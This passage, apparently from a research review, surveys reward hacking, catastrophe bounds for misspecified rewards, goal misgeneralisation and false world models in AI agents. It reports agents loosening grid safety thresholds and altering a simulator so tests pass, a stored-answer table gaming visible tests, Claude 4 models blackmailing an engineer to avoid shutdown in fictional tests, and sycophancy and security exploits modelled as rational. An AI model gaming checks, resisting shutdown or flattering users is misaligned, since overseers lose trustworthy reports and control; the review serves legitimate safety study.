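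But this gap includes failures that are closer to poor programming than to gaming. A common one was a database whose commands worked alone but not together. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this failure as deliberate, and deliberate exploits were rare. A stronger model can therefore narrow the gap just by programming better, so a narrower gap is compatible with Thaman's finding that reinforcement learning is associated with more shortcuts. The gap also grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code needed. People tend to give longer tasks to more capable agents, so some of the benefit of a stronger model may disappear in practice. Both benchmarks date from May 2026, and companies have released stronger models since.

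### Optimisation without further training

Companies usually stop adjusting a model's internal parameters before they deploy it, but the optimisation pressure on a flawed objective can keep growing afterwards. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a loop in which an agent acts, sees the result and takes it into account when it acts again. This loop can optimise a score, with harmful side effects, even though nobody is training the model. The dissertation calls this *in-context reward hacking*, after the *context*, the text that a model has in front of it as it works.

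Suppose an agent writes a charity's appeals and sees how much money each one raises. It keeps what raised the most and makes the next appeal a little stronger. After twenty rounds the appeals may be badly misleading, even though the model is the same one that wrote a good first draft. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that this kind of adaptation is often called in-context reinforcement learning.

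In *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code generation, a model writes a program and receives feedback from tests, some of which are wrong. The model can't change the tests and should leave its program alone if it is correct, but even recent models often altered correct code to satisfy a wrong test.

The loop can also lie outside the model. In *SpecBench*, a separate search program repeatedly prompted the agent for new versions of its code and used their scores on the visible tests to choose which to develop. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. An early attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search selected another attempt, a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97 per cent of those tests and none of the hidden ones.

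Zhao and colleagues found that more search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and sometimes widened it. A company that tests a model on single answers may therefore underestimate how large the gap will be when the same model can try a hundred times and keep the answer with the best visible score.

### When full optimisation leads to catastrophe

A fake compiler is a nuisance that someone will notice the first time they use it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a flawed reward would lead to something far worse. Their theory is about *consequentialist* objectives, which score an agent only on the outcome, meaning the whole course of events that follows, such as every log entry and test result over the life of a piece of software. Such objectives appeal to designers because they can reward a cure for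 cancer without knowing how to find one. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as when an agent learns to imitate people.

Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, and outages fall. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes its tests. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent could hardly have caused this, because the engineers would have rejected its code.

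In the formal version, the designer's true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer writes a proxy for this reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The first is an *uninformed policy*, which contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot that runs on an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The second is a supremely capable agent that maximises an *uninformed reward*, a reward function that also lacks this information. The agent would do everything in its power to bring about an arbitrary state of the world, and almost any such state would be terrible for people. They call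 performance *catastrophic* if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

T is the threshold, and q is the value of maximising the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. The probability p is the highest average chance a fully informed agent would have of bringing about any single outcome, where the average is over all the environments the agent might face. It is tiny if outcomes are very detailed.

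A toy case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose only one outcome in 100 is safe, with a value of 1, and the rest are worth 0. An uninformed policy is safe 90 per cent of the time, and the designer will accept 50 per cent. The outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy value. Since the designer doesn't know which group that will be, the proxy must contain useful information about all of them. In this case q is about 0.06 and the expression in square brackets is about 1.1 bits, so the proxy needs more than 1,000 bits in total.

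With a billion groups, the proxy would need more than a billion bits. A person's choice between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the designer would need more than a billion such choices. The largest dataset Aouad and colleagues used had 300,000. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far higher for the energy grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

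Less capability can produce a better result. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that is penalized for departing from the best uninformed policies. They prove that if some of those policies turn out better than others, there is a proxy and a penalty strength with which the agent will do better than any uninformed policy, however little information the designer can supply. They call this Goldilocks' law. On the grid, an agent that could only reschedule routine maintenance would have few ways to reduce outages except by preventing faults. The guarantee is weak because it provides no method for finding the right proxy or penalty, and the improvement may be very small.

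### How well the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the reward at the start, but engineers could review the grid agent's changes every week and penalise it for loosening the thresholds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on revising a proxy suggests that this can work if people act quickly enough. Marklund and colleagues list continual learning of human preferences as a possible remedy, but do not settle when it would be enough. The engineers would still have to notice the problem in time, and an altered simulator makes that harder.

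The theorem also assumes that the agent fully maximises its reward. Companies usually train a model for a limited time, penalise it for moving too far from its starting point and then freeze it. A frozen model isn't explicitly searching for the highest possible score, though it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave that case to future work. The theorem also doesn't give the level of capability at which the danger begins. Judging by the phase transitions Pan and colleagues found, that level may not be obvious beforehand.

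The assumption that the agent knows its environment almost perfectly complicates the energy example. A blackout is itself an outage, so an agent that understood the grid perfectly would risk one only if its proxy made the risk worthwhile. That could happen if the proxy counted a region-wide blackout as a single outage, the same as each of the small shutdowns it replaced. If the proxy instead counted the hours each household spent without power, a fully informed agent would probably leave the thresholds alone. An agent that underestimated the risk might still loosen them, but the disaster would then result from its mistaken beliefs about the grid.

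The assumption most open to doubt is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike nearly all of them, so a few examples can teach an agent a great deal about human preferences. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known categories and every outcome in a category has the same value. In this version, p is the chance of reaching a category, which could be much higher. If "no town loses power" were such a category, a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and the theorem would require very little information.

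Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together, so a whole category may be about as hard to reach as any one outcome in it. That seems doubtful for broad categories, which an agent can usually reach in many ways. They could also say that "no town loses power" is too broad, because it includes futures in which every town keeps its power but something else goes terribly wrong. This reply is better, since a proxy tends to miss failures of that kind. The disagreement is then about how narrow a category must be before all the outcomes in it are equally good, and the theorem can't settle that.

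The terabyte figure is also questionable. It measures the information needed to describe an outcome in full, but the bound depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are. If one outcome in a million were acceptable, picking one out would take only about 20 bits. The bound would reach terabytes only if acceptable outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. That might be true if most possible outcomes are meaningless jumbles of log entries, but the claim needs its own evidence.

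### A revised definition of catastrophe

In November 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy proposed different baselines in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They had first measured catastrophe against a supremely capable agent with an unrelated goal, including in an early version of their March paper. But nobody can say how bad that baseline is without knowing what such an agent could achieve in a given environment.

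The new *baseline value* is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. For the grid, the engineers keep running it themselves. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, this course of events is a random sequence of states, independent of the true reward, whose probabilities have the shortest possible description as a computer program.

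Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city. A very short program can destroy it by filling the world with random blocks or with air. But a program that short is very unlikely to produce something the player would hate even more, such as a city of giant spiders. The orthogonal value therefore represents the loss of what people have built, which is bad but much better than what a malicious agent could do.

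Catastrophe then becomes a matter of degree. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if:

value ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In a small grid-based example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that breaks a vase and lowers the value to 7.7 is catastrophic to a degree of about 0.01, while one that lowers it to 3.9 reaches 0.5. Of the 7.8, 4.1 comes from the good state people have already achieved and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that prevented all further improvements without destroying anything would therefore reach a degree of about 0.47.

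The measure averages over everything the designer is unsure about, so it can assign the same degree to very different risks. A design with a one-in-ten chance of reducing the value to zero, and no effect otherwise, gets the same degree, 0.1, as a design that always reduces the value by a tenth. Most people would consider the first far more dangerous.

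## Learning the wrong goal from a correct reward

Even a correct reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal, because the reward can only correct behaviour that occurs in training. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a point for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze. A mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner will take the same routes and earn the same reward until someone moves the cheese.

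According to Shah and colleagues, which goal an agent learns depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers its network starts with, and partly on its *inductive biases*, the patterns it learns most readily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper about getting AI systems to reveal what they know, proves in general that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere, though it doesn't show how likely this is.

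In this failure, unlike in reward hacking, the agent scores poorly even on the reward it trained on. The boat in CoastRunners did very well on its training reward, but a mouse sitting in an empty corner earns nothing.

### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

An agent that scores badly in a new situation may simply have stopped working. To separate the two cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what the agent did. The "device" explanation treats the policy as an arbitrary rule that links situations to actions. The "agent" explanation treats it as an attempt to maximise some reward function. Each explanation gives a probability to the observed trajectory, τ, which is the sequence of states and actions:

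p_agent(τ) = sum over objectives R of p(τ given R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of p(τ given d) × prior(d)

The priors express how plausible each objective or rule was before anyone watched the agent. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. The same calculation identifies the behavioural objective by showing which objectives best explain the behaviour.

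Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid where the possible objectives were the squares an agent could reach. One policy reliably went to the square where the goal used to be, and its path was about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation than the device one. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started somewhere else, and the method gave it only a 7 per cent probability of being an agent. The calculation is seldom practical outside toy cases, because a sensible prior over objectives is hard to choose and the sums soon become too large to compute.

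Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could have achieved the intended objective in the new situation. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would let it do the task well. A mouse that had to be retrained from scratch to find cheese outside the corner would therefore have a capability problem, whatever goal its behaviour suggested.

Langosco and colleagues also give two conditions that goal misgeneralisation needs. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new places. An agent that always trains in one maze tends to memorise a series of moves, and falls apart when the maze changes. Second, some other goal must go along with the intended one in training and come apart from it later. (They call this other goal a "proxy", but it isn't a proxy reward, since nobody wrote it down or trained the agent on it.)

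Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but the agent may still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the other goal when that goal is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often.

### Coins, mazes and keys

Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave points, 10 in all. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

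Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without this change, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so "move right" does not fully describe what it learned.

The mouse behaved much the same way, going to the top right corner and ignoring cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, so that going to the exact corner didn't always work. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

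In another maze, the researchers trained the mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n=102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape. A person who had seen only yellow lines in training couldn't tell which mattered and might have to ask.

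An agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys led to more reward. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

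Different parts of an agent may learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose its actions, and a *critic*, whose estimates of future reward guided the actor's training. The critic gave much higher estimates at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Someone who had inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop just before the wall, where the critic's estimates were highest.

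### Failures nobody planned

An agent's own actions can create the conditions that expose its wrong goal. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields gave protection but no points. The agent trained in games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present and shields were worth having. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained in games of 100 steps, which had experienced play without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in games of 200 steps.

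An agent's growing skill can itself cause the shift. Shah and colleagues also had an agent chop trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and never recovered.

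The agent that followed an "anti-expert" through a series of coloured spheres had never received a reward for following a partner. Shah and colleagues found this failure in an agent from an earlier project; they didn't design it. Gopher, the language model that asked "What's 6?", generalised well in one respect, since it also asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns. But its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables, and it asked a needless question instead.

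With a commercial language model, it can be hard to tell whether the reward was correct. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned only to be informative. However, the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the reward was wrong. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations. They also say that they designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

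### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

A more useful theory would predict the learned goal from the training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) attempts this with agents in small mazes. Each agent trained to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second object. This produced 108 agents, and another 190 trained with a distracting object present at some stage.

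Brown and Young tested every agent in 276 environments, each containing a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Some of the objects had shapes that no agent had trained on.

They first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent. For each agent, they gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores determined the probability that the agent would choose one object over the other. Scores based on three-quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted its preference in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. This is high, given that nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. But the predictions were based on the agent's other choices, so the result does not yet show whether its choices can be predicted from its training.

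The scores showed that shape usually affected what the agents learned more than colour did, and that crosses had the strongest effect. Langosco and colleagues' mouse had preferred colour, so there is probably no simple rule for which feature an agent will favour. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still pursued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one.

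Brown and Young predict this with *latent policy gradients*, a method that represents each agent by ten numbers instead of its network's 4.8 million parameters and simulates how training would change those numbers. In a simplified version, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target, and the features that the network learns faster receive more of the increase.

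Suppose the target is 12 and the network learns crosses twice as fast as it learns red or diamonds:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 8 | 4 | 6 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 6 because it is red. The second stage only has to add another 6 points, 2 to red and 4 to crosses, so crosses end up with half the value they would have had without the earlier training. Diamonds keep all of their value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. The full method also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another.

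Using only the training sequence, the method correctly predicted 87.7 per cent of the agents' clear preferences. Accuracy was 79.0 per cent when Brown and Young ignored how often an agent reached neither object. They had fitted the method to these same agents, but its errors were only slightly larger for agents they had left out of the fitting. A version that used only the last stage of training was right 77.3 per cent of the time, so the earlier stage matters. A version that was given both goals but not their order was right 87.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that order usually matters much less.

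All the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm, and each training sequence was run only once. Additive values suit objects made of a colour and a shape, but may not suit goals such as honesty.

### Language models that behave well only where they trained

Companies also train language models in stages, on tasks that differ from those users later bring. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which success at one set of tasks leads to failure at another. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters who answer multiple-choice questions. Alice correctly answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B. Bob does the reverse. The trained model behaved like each character about half the time.

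Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those labelled B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge it needed. Training on B instead made it Bob, with the opposite result. The pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers used two different sets of questions instead of the labels.

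The policy-gradient rule described earlier for single answers explains the result if it also applies to whole policies, such as Alice's and Bob's. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in an idealised model of this kind, any policy that earns less reward than the best one eventually disappears. If several policies tie for the best reward, the one that was most common at the start increases its lead over the others. So if two policies earn the maximum reward in training, but one would behave badly afterwards, training will favour the bad one if it starts out even slightly more common.

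In another experiment, the labels were years. Three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 moved the model mostly to the character with the 2025 cutoff, and training on questions from 2026 moved it to the one with the 2026 cutoff. Its accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero, which was inevitable because none of the characters answered them. The experiment does show how a developer could keep retraining a model on the latest tasks, see it improve each time and still have a model that fails on the next year's tasks.

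Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the failures into their models and stress that natural failures may look different. Their work shows that reinforcement learning can bring out a bad rule that a model already contains, but not that ordinary training creates such rules.

### Alignment training that carried over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training did little to determine how the models behaved as agents, so the models relied instead on what they had learned from their original training text, including stories about dangerous AI.

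Two findings support this explanation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because it relied less on what it had learned about Claude's character. Misbehaviour also fell during later reinforcement learning, so that stage was probably not rewarding it.

To correct this, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it resisted temptation in scenarios like the tests. This only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples in which the model also gave ethical reasons for its choice reduced it to about 3 per cent. But training on these test-like scenarios did not improve the model's behaviour in a separate, broader audit.

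Very different examples worked better. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked the model for advice, so the model itself had nothing to gain by misbehaving. A small set of these conversations improved the test results as much as a set of test-like material about 28 times larger, and it also improved the audit results. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

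In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. Blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of these texts were about blackmail.

This may be because an example of good behaviour fits many goals, including "refuse in scenarios like this one", while an explanation fits fewer. Kutasov and colleagues similarly suspect that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, but they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

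The improvements from the constitution documents survived further reinforcement learning, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it was a much easier test than months of training on code. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes later work on automating this kind of alignment training, also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards it for doing so.

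### Making training more varied

The most direct remedy is to train the agent in situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour. Moving a few coins was enough in CoinRun, but the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an AI system that learns to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants. Few designers at that time would have thought to include a pandemic in the training. Once the pandemic begins, the system keeps booking tables and talks her out of video calls.

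Including a few unusual cases may not be enough either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose each maze is worth between 0 and 1 point, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training never finds the perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 points of the best average, it may well stop at this one. The paper's first theorem shows more generally that training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than training's margin of error.

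The alternative, *minimax-regret training*, searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest and trains it on those. *Regret* is the difference between what the agent earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is elsewhere, so it keeps getting mazes with the cheese elsewhere until it learns to follow the cheese. According to the second theorem, if the agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its reward in deployment will be within the same margin of the best possible. This holds when the deployment levels are any mixture of those available in training.

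Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three sets of mazes. With ordinary training, agents kept learning the wrong goal until the revealing levels made up about 10 per cent of the total in two of the sets, and about 1 per cent in the third. Regret-based methods usually needed far fewer. The best one worked even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing, but it was given the highest possible score for each level, which a designer would rarely know.

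A practical method has to estimate that score, for example from the agent's best result so far. This estimate worked poorly in a game with keys and chests, where the agent seldom did well by chance in the revealing levels. One regret-based method performed worse there than ordinary training. The methods also failed when there were no revealing levels, unless the program modifying the levels could create some.

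The theory assumes that the reward is reliable in these rare levels. But designers are least likely to have considered such situations when they wrote the reward, so searching for high regret may lead the agent to levels where the reward is wrong. Some situations are also impossible to train on, such as real tasks from next year.

Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep track of several goals that fit its training, and ask a person when those goals would lead to different actions. The mouse would then ask about the red line and the yellow gem. But some goal will nearly always lead to a different action from the others, so an agent that acts only when they all match may ask constantly.

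### Whether "wrong goal" is the right description

Shah and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralisation is a type of generalisation failure, in which a network does well on its training data and badly on something new. They separate it from failures in which the network stops acting competently, because goal misgeneralisation can do more damage. That difference is a reason to describe these cases in terms of goals, though a sceptic could say that doing so adds nothing to calling them ordinary generalisation errors.

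Describing an agent by its goal is also useful when it predicts something new. The hypothesis that the CoinRun agent had learned to move right, and not to reach the wall, correctly predicted that it would go through the wall. Brown and Young's scores predicted choices that they had not used to calculate them. If the agents had been failing at random, neither prediction would have worked. The description is less helpful for the model that imitated Alice, because "answers A and refuses B" already says everything that a goal would. (Whether agents in general have coherent goals is a wider dispute, which a later section covers.)

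*Misgeneralization as a misnomer* raises a different objection, that the term suggests an agent had the right concept and extended it badly. Primates that invent condoms have not misapplied a concept of genetic fitness, because that concept never guided them. The same may be true of the CoinRun agent, since the coin had no noticeable effect on its critic. Shah and colleagues' definition still works because it refers only to behaviour, but the distinction matters when trying to repair the agent. Teaching it to recognise coins in unusual places would help if it had been looking for coins, but not if it had only been moving right, because it would then recognise the coin and still run past it.

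## Acting rationally on a false model of the world

An agent can want the right thing and still do harm if every model of the world it can form is false. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) give the example of an instructor who wants students to perform well and praises or criticises each performance. Performance in their model is pure luck, so students usually do better after a poor performance and worse after a good one. If the instructor praises every above-average performance and criticises the rest, criticised students will improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and praised students will get worse by the same amount, so criticism will seem to work and praise will seem to do damage.

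More experience won't correct this. The instructor assumes that each performance equals the last one, plus the effect of the praise or criticism, plus luck. If the model also included a number for how much of the last performance carries over, the instructor could learn that nothing carries over and that neither praise nor criticism makes any difference. Without that number, the instructor ends up criticising even some good performances, and an instructor who doesn't mind giving undeserved criticism will criticise everyone.

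### When the truth is not among the options

A *Bayesian* learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each a probability. After every observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that made the observation likely and lowers the others. If the truth is outside the set, the learner's confidence moves to whichever hypothesis is least bad. The measure of badness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

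D(P, Q) = sum over outcomes y of P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

P(y) is the true probability of an outcome y, and Q(y) is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero if P and Q match exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, 50 per cent and 80 per cent. The divergence is about 0.08 for the 50 per cent hypothesis and 0.03 for the 80 per cent one. If the learner starts by giving them equal probability and sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, it will favour 80 per cent by about 224 to 1. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds are more than 10²³ to 1, so the extra data has made the learner almost certain of a false hypothesis.

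A person might notice that heads kept coming up less often than expected and think of a new hypothesis. The learner in this theory can only compare the hypotheses it started with, and the alternative fits even worse.

### When the agent supplies its own evidence

A coin lands the same way whatever the learner believes. An agent that acts on its beliefs also affects what it sees next, and those observations then shape its beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo call a resting point of this loop a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. It has two conditions:

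- The agent's actions are the best ones available, given what it believes.
- The agent believes only the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions it actually takes.

The ordinary Nash equilibrium of game theory has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs. Berk was a statistician who in 1966 studied where beliefs end up when every hypothesis is false. Because of the averaging in the second condition, a hypothesis can be badly wrong about actions the agent never takes without losing any credibility.

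A hypothetical assistant wants to give correct answers. Its users tell it things that are false, and it can either agree or correct them. It can't check the facts, so it relies on users' approval, and it assumes they approve of an answer exactly when it is correct. Since either the user or the correction must be right, the assistant infers that the approval rates for agreeing and correcting add up to 100 per cent. In reality, users approve of 70 per cent of agreements and 90 per cent of corrections.

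| What the assistant does | Approval it sees | Approval it expects from switching | Approval switching would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 70% | 30% | 90% |
| Always corrects | 90% | 10% | 70% |

Both rows are Berk–Nash equilibria. An assistant that starts by agreeing concludes that its users are right 70 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. Its predictions about the approval it receives are perfect, so checking them would reveal nothing wrong.

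An uninformed agent could discover its mistake by experimenting, but this assistant may not. Suppose it corrects one user in ten. Those corrections do very well, but the assistant has to explain all its results with a single number, the share of users who are right. Its results from agreeing fit a share of 70 per cent, and its results from correcting fit 10 per cent. The best overall fit is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10, or 64 per cent. Because this is above 50 per cent, agreeing still looks better. Correcting would look better only if the assistant corrected more than a third of its users.

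A false model can also be harmless, if its errors don't affect the decision. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker whose tax rate rises with income. If the worker thinks tax is a fixed share of all income, they underestimate the tax on extra earnings and work too much. If they think it is a fixed sum plus a fixed share of income, which is also false, they work the right amount, because that model gives the correct tax on the next pound at their actual income.

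The behaviour of an agent with a false model might also never settle. Esponda and Pouzo prove only that if it settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In another of their examples, a monopolist sells 34 units at a price of 2 and only 2 units at a price of 10, but none of the models it considers allows demand to fall so steeply. After a long spell at the low price, the best of these models predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would earn 100 instead of 68. The monopolist raises the price, sells 2 units, and then has reason to lower the price again.

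### Flattery and deception as rational mistakes

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to language models. They argue that *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users who are wrong, can be a rational response to a false world model, and they say the same of hallucination and deception. The arithmetic in the assistant example is theirs, although their assistant values approval for its own sake. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, and the true approval rates are p for agreeing and q for correcting, it comes to believe that agreeing wins approval at the rate

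θ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − q)

and it agrees whenever θ is above one half. This gives four main cases:

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Above half | Below half | Always agrees |
| Below half | Above half | Always corrects |
| Above half | Above half | Either, depending on how it starts |
| Below half | Below half | Switches back and forth |

In the last case, trying either answer makes the other look better. If agreeing wins approval 30 per cent of the time, the assistant expects correcting to win it 70 per cent of the time. It tries correcting, wins approval 40 per cent of the time, and now expects 60 per cent from agreeing.

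An assistant that knew how often honesty and flattery each win approval would choose whichever wins it more often. An assistant with the false model is guaranteed to be honest only if honesty wins approval more than half the time and flattery wins it less than half the time, so rewarding honesty more than flattery isn't enough. The analysis of hallucination uses the same equations, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement, so it adds no separate support.

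If users approve of agreement more often than disagreement, an assistant whose objective is approval will flatter them even with perfect knowledge, and the fault is in its reward. The world model is at fault only when honesty would have won more approval and the assistant flatters anyway.

Xu and colleagues model deception as a gamble. An agent can report honestly and earn 10 points, or exploit a security system and gain 100 points if it escapes detection but lose 100 if it is caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score if the risk of detection is below 45 per cent. The agent learns about this risk, but can only believe values within a fixed range.

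If the agent can only believe in risks below 45 per cent, it always exploits. For example, if the true risk is 90 per cent and the agent can't believe in any risk above 10 per cent, it expects to gain 80 points each time, loses 80 on average, and never stops. If it can only believe in risks above 45 per cent, it always reports honestly, even when exploiting carries no risk. If it can believe in risks both above and below 45 per cent and the true risk is above 45 per cent, honesty can be stable. But an honest agent never tests the risk, so nothing prevents it from forming an optimistic belief and exploiting again.

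This model describes an agent that misjudges the risk of getting caught. The agent's actions don't cause anyone to form a false belief, and the model would apply equally to a reckless driver.

### What the experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tested both models on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They did not train any of these LLMs, which learned only from the prompt, where the results of the previous ten rounds were listed.

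In the first experiment, a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model had to choose between agreeing and correcting the user. A program then gave a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1, which the model was instructed to maximise. Xu and colleagues varied each answer's chance of scoring 1 across a grid of 100 combinations, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each combination. They measured how often the model agreed in the last ten rounds and how often it switched answers.

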